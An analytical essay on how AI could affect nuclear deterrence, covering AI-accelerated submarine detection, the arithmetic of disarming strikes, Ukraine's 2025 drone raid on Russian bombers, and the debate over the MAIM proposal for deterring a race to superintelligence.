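OpenAI researchers Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), in *AI and International Security*, imagine that by 2030 AI speeds up progress in undersea sensing tenfold. The next decade would then bring a century of progress, so sensors in 2040 would be as good as those otherwise expected in 2130. The United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class missile submarines. Before the last of them first went on patrol, submarine detection would be 50 years beyond the level otherwise expected when that submarine retired.

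They offer this as an illustration, not a forecast, and it assumes that every stage of the work speeds up. If sea trials take 30 per cent of development time and AI cannot shorten them, making everything else ten times faster cuts the total time to 37 per cent of what it was (0.3 + 0.07). Progress is then only 2.7 times faster, so ten years bring 27 years' worth. That could still upset plans for a submarine meant to serve for decades.

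AI might speed up a breakthrough in sensors that would make submarines easier to find. Pruet and colleagues note that superconductors make very sensitive magnetic sensors, and that AI is beginning to help in the search for superconductors that work at higher temperatures, which would be easier to use at sea. A submarine's magnetic field weakens with the cube of distance, so a sensor has to be 1,000 times as sensitive to detect it from ten times as far away. According to Pimpale, Chinese researchers built a detector in 2017 that could find a submarine 6 kilometres away. Covering 50 million square kilometres of ocean would take more than 440,000 such detectors, but only about 4,400 if each had a range of 60 kilometres and background noise did not hide the signal. No such breakthrough has been confirmed, so the danger to submarines remains speculative, but a single discovery could make it much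 more serious.

### How certain an attacker would have to be

Suppose a country has 100 launchers with one missile each, and an attacker has the same chance of destroying each one. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of destroying all of them is the individual chance raised to the power of 100. In the last column, a missile defence also stops 90 per cent of the surviving missiles.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Chance of destroying all 100 | Average number of survivors | Chance that no missile lands, with missile defence |
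|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% | 5 | 61% |
| 99% | 37% | 1 | 90% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 0.1 | 99% |

The first two columns support Winter-Levy and Lalwani, because even an attacker with excellent intelligence would almost certainly miss something. The last column shows why Pimpale emphasises missile defence so heavily, since even a moderately good system makes up for many of the attacker's mistakes.

Independence is a strong assumption, because one decoy design might fool the attacker's software everywhere, or one cloudy day might blind all its laser satellites. Suppose the attacker's surveillance works perfectly 95 per cent of the time and otherwise fails completely. The chance of destroying each launcher is still 95 per cent, but the chance of destroying all of them rises from 0.6 to 95 per cent. The attacker also has a 5 per cent chance of facing all 100 missiles. Shared weaknesses therefore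 make both complete success and complete failure more likely, and the attacker cannot rehearse the strike to learn which to expect.

An average of five missiles survive in both cases. If the attacker values its prize at 100 and the damage from each missile that lands at 1,000, its expected damage without missile defence is 5,000. It breaks even only if the average number of missiles that land falls to 0.1. Lalwani doubts that a president would believe an AI system's report of the position of every Chinese nuclear weapon, let alone act on it. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union even when it alone had nuclear weapons.

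In a crisis, leaders may be comparing a first strike with the risk of being attacked, rather than with peace. Suppose a government thinks there is a probability *q* that its rival will soon fire all 100 of its missiles. If the government waits, it can expect 100*q* missiles to land. If it strikes first and destroys 95 per cent of them, it can expect five. A government that cared only about limiting damage would therefore strike whenever *q* exceeded 5 per cent. If it could destroy only half the missiles, *q* would have to exceed 50 per cent. Better counterforce can therefore weaken crisis stability long before it makes an unprovoked attack attractive.

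Winter-Levy describes a long dispute about whether such partial success matters. Many academics think it does not, because even a tenth of Russia's arsenal would devastate the United States. American policy, however, has long assumed that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. This suggests that the danger is real if a government holds the second view or even suspects that its rival does.

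Pimpale and Winter-Levy expect threatened states to respond by building more warheads and taking less time to decide. Some would delegate launch authority or move their launchers around more, which raises the risk of accidents. These changes could begin as soon as governments believed their forces might become vulnerable, even if no one ever built the systems Pimpale describes.

### Whether wider access would help

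Pimpale's argument requires one side's costs to fall much faster than the other's. If AI cut both sides' costs tenfold, the interceptor in the earlier example would cost $1 million and the missile $100,000, so the interceptor would still cost ten times as much as the missile. Wider access to AI would therefore help preserve deterrence between countries that can both turn it into weapons.

The lead would also have to last. Pimpale puts the American lead over China at seven months, but the military programme would take two to five years. China would reach the AI ability that started the programme long before the United States finished it. The lead could grow if better AI speeds up AI research, or if companies stop losing secrets when researchers change jobs. Otherwise, neither country looks likely to gain a decisive advantage over the other.

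Russia is in a weaker position. Pimpale expects it to depend on open-weight models several years behind the frontier. Smaller nuclear states have even less industry to put such models to use. But they can also buy decoys and nets, which don't require matching a rival's AI, and wider access to AI could help them find flaws in their own command networks.

Wider access to AI could make deterrence less stable between neighbours with small nuclear arsenals. Commercial radar satellites can already photograph moving trucks, and a state with a modest budget could use AI to search the pictures for its neighbour's launchers. If an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each launcher, it has a 60 per cent chance of destroying all of them when there are ten, but only a 0.6 per cent chance when there are 100. The attacker would still need missiles that could arrive before the launchers moved.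 Even so, surveillance that poses little danger to Russia might frighten a state with ten launchers.

Whether a gap in AI or its spread is more dangerous therefore depends on the size of a state's arsenal. A large gap is the greater danger to big arsenals, because only a very advanced state could hope to find and destroy hundreds of dispersed weapons. For small arsenals, the spread of ordinary surveillance and accurate weapons may be dangerous sooner.

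### Cheap drones against nuclear bombers

Ukraine has shown that cheap weapons can damage even a very large nuclear force. On 1 June 2025 it launched 117 small drones from trucks near several Russian air bases. Ukraine said they hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated that they hit about 20 and destroyed about 10 of those. Kritik Bakış's *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* quotes an analyst as saying that one $500 drone had destroyed a bomber worth tens of millions of dollars. At that price, all 117 drones would have cost less than $60,000, although the trucks and the long preparation must have cost much more.

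Moscow had warned that a conventional attack on its strategic forces could bring a nuclear response, but it answered Ukraine's raid on its bombers with large missile and drone attacks on Ukrainian cities. *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* presents the raid as part of a wider failure of nuclear deterrence. The raid is good evidence that a nuclear threat may not deter a limited conventional attack by a country already fighting for its survival. It is much weaker evidence about attempts to disarm a nuclear power, because Russia still had its submarines and land-based missiles, and Ukraine had no means of destroying them. Russia had also been firing conventional missiles at Ukraine from its bombers, so Moscow could treat the raid as part of the existing war.

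A country that kept most of its nuclear weapons on aircraft at two or three airfields might react differently. It could lose its deterrent in a similar raid, and might launch on the first report of drones. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz describes this pressure on governments unsure that they could retaliate.

Drones threaten weapons that are in the open and stay in one place. Drones that carry small explosive charges cannot break open a missile silo or reach a submarine on patrol. Mobile launchers in a garrison or submarines in port may be more exposed.

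Smuggling can also help the side that wants to retaliate. Winter-Levy suggested that a state facing perfect missile defences could hide small nuclear devices in enemy territory, much as Ukraine hid its drones. The state could then still retaliate, so the defences would not guarantee an attacker's safety. But the hidden devices would create grave new dangers of theft, accident and discovery.

### Deterring a race for superintelligence

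A state that fears falling behind could try to stop its rival's AI from advancing. Pimpale thinks this would work only early on, because sabotaging a data centre achieves little once the rival has a sufficiently capable system. Such sabotage is the basis of a theory of deterrence in *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang.

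Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a state with sole control of superintelligence could invent weapons that overwhelmed every rival and perhaps cancelled their nuclear deterrents. It might also lose control of the AI, with disastrous results for everyone. Rivals would not trust a promise to use it peacefully, so they would threaten to disrupt the project before it succeeded. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes possible means ranging from cyberattacks on data centres to physical strikes on their computers and power supply. Knowing that rivals could do this, no great power would try to gain sole control of superintelligence, a condition Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

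The strategy combines deterrence with competitiveness and nonproliferation. Competitiveness means using AI to strengthen a country's economy and armed forces. Nonproliferation means keeping dangerous AI from terrorists and other rogue actors, for example by controlling advanced chips and the trained parameters of powerful models. The great powers would therefore restrain one another while jointly limiting the spread of AI to those who could not be deterred. The strategy is more compatible with a few states having similar abilities than with anyone being able to download the most capable models.

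Despite its name, MAIM differs from mutually assured destruction because it relies on a standing threat to attack preventively, before a rival becomes too strong, rather than a threat to retaliate after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, accept this difference and compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They therefore reject the objection that sabotage is hard to attribute, since a project can fail, and its owner can fear that it will, even if nobody knows who sabotaged it.

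Critics also doubt that states would know what they must not do. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, contrasts MAIM with nuclear deterrence, where an attack is a clear red line. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* argues that the current proposal does not meet the conditions for stable deterrence, which include a clearly communicated red line and a credible threat. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that fully automated AI research, in which AI systems design their own successors, would be one such line. They add that vague threats can work, since no rival has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid, even though Washington has never said exactly what would trigger a military response.

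That example is less helpful than it seems, because a nationwide power cut is easy to notice, while automated research could take place inside a data centre that looks the same from outside. The strategy therefore needs inspections or very good spies. Another critic, David Abecassis, warns that such research could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too quickly for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put the time at months to years, and that states could choose an earlier red line if necessary. An earlier line would give rivals more time, but it would also forbid more research that states find useful, so they would have more reason to cross it.

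Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND object that sabotage may not deter, because a state that gives up its project loses the same thing as a state whose project is destroyed. Suppose superintelligence would be worth 100 and the project costs 10. If sabotage has an 80 per cent chance of succeeding, the project is still worth 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10. The state gives up only if that chance is above 90 per cent. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even against a state that keeps going, because the state has to spend money on protection and may choose safer methods. Its refusal to negotiate would also reveal its intentions. These are real benefits, but they slow the state down rather than deter it.

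The most serious objection to MAIM is that it could start a war. Rivals with poor intelligence might attack a project that posed no threat. Hendrycks and Khoja say the AI race would create this danger even without MAIM, which tries to reduce it through talks, inspections and a gradual series of responses. Their answer is more convincing about those measures, which would help whether or not states threatened sabotage, than about the threat of sabotage itself. They want governments to become more accepting of sabotage in self-defence, and that would make a mistaken attack easier to justify.

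Pruet and colleagues suggest that a state that is behind loses more by attacking than by waiting if AI brings gradual gains, but that attacking may look safer if it expects its rival to gain a sudden and decisive advantage. Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of either disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. Access to models close to the frontier would give such a country less reason to fight, but releasing them openly would also give them to the groups that the strategy is meant to exclude.
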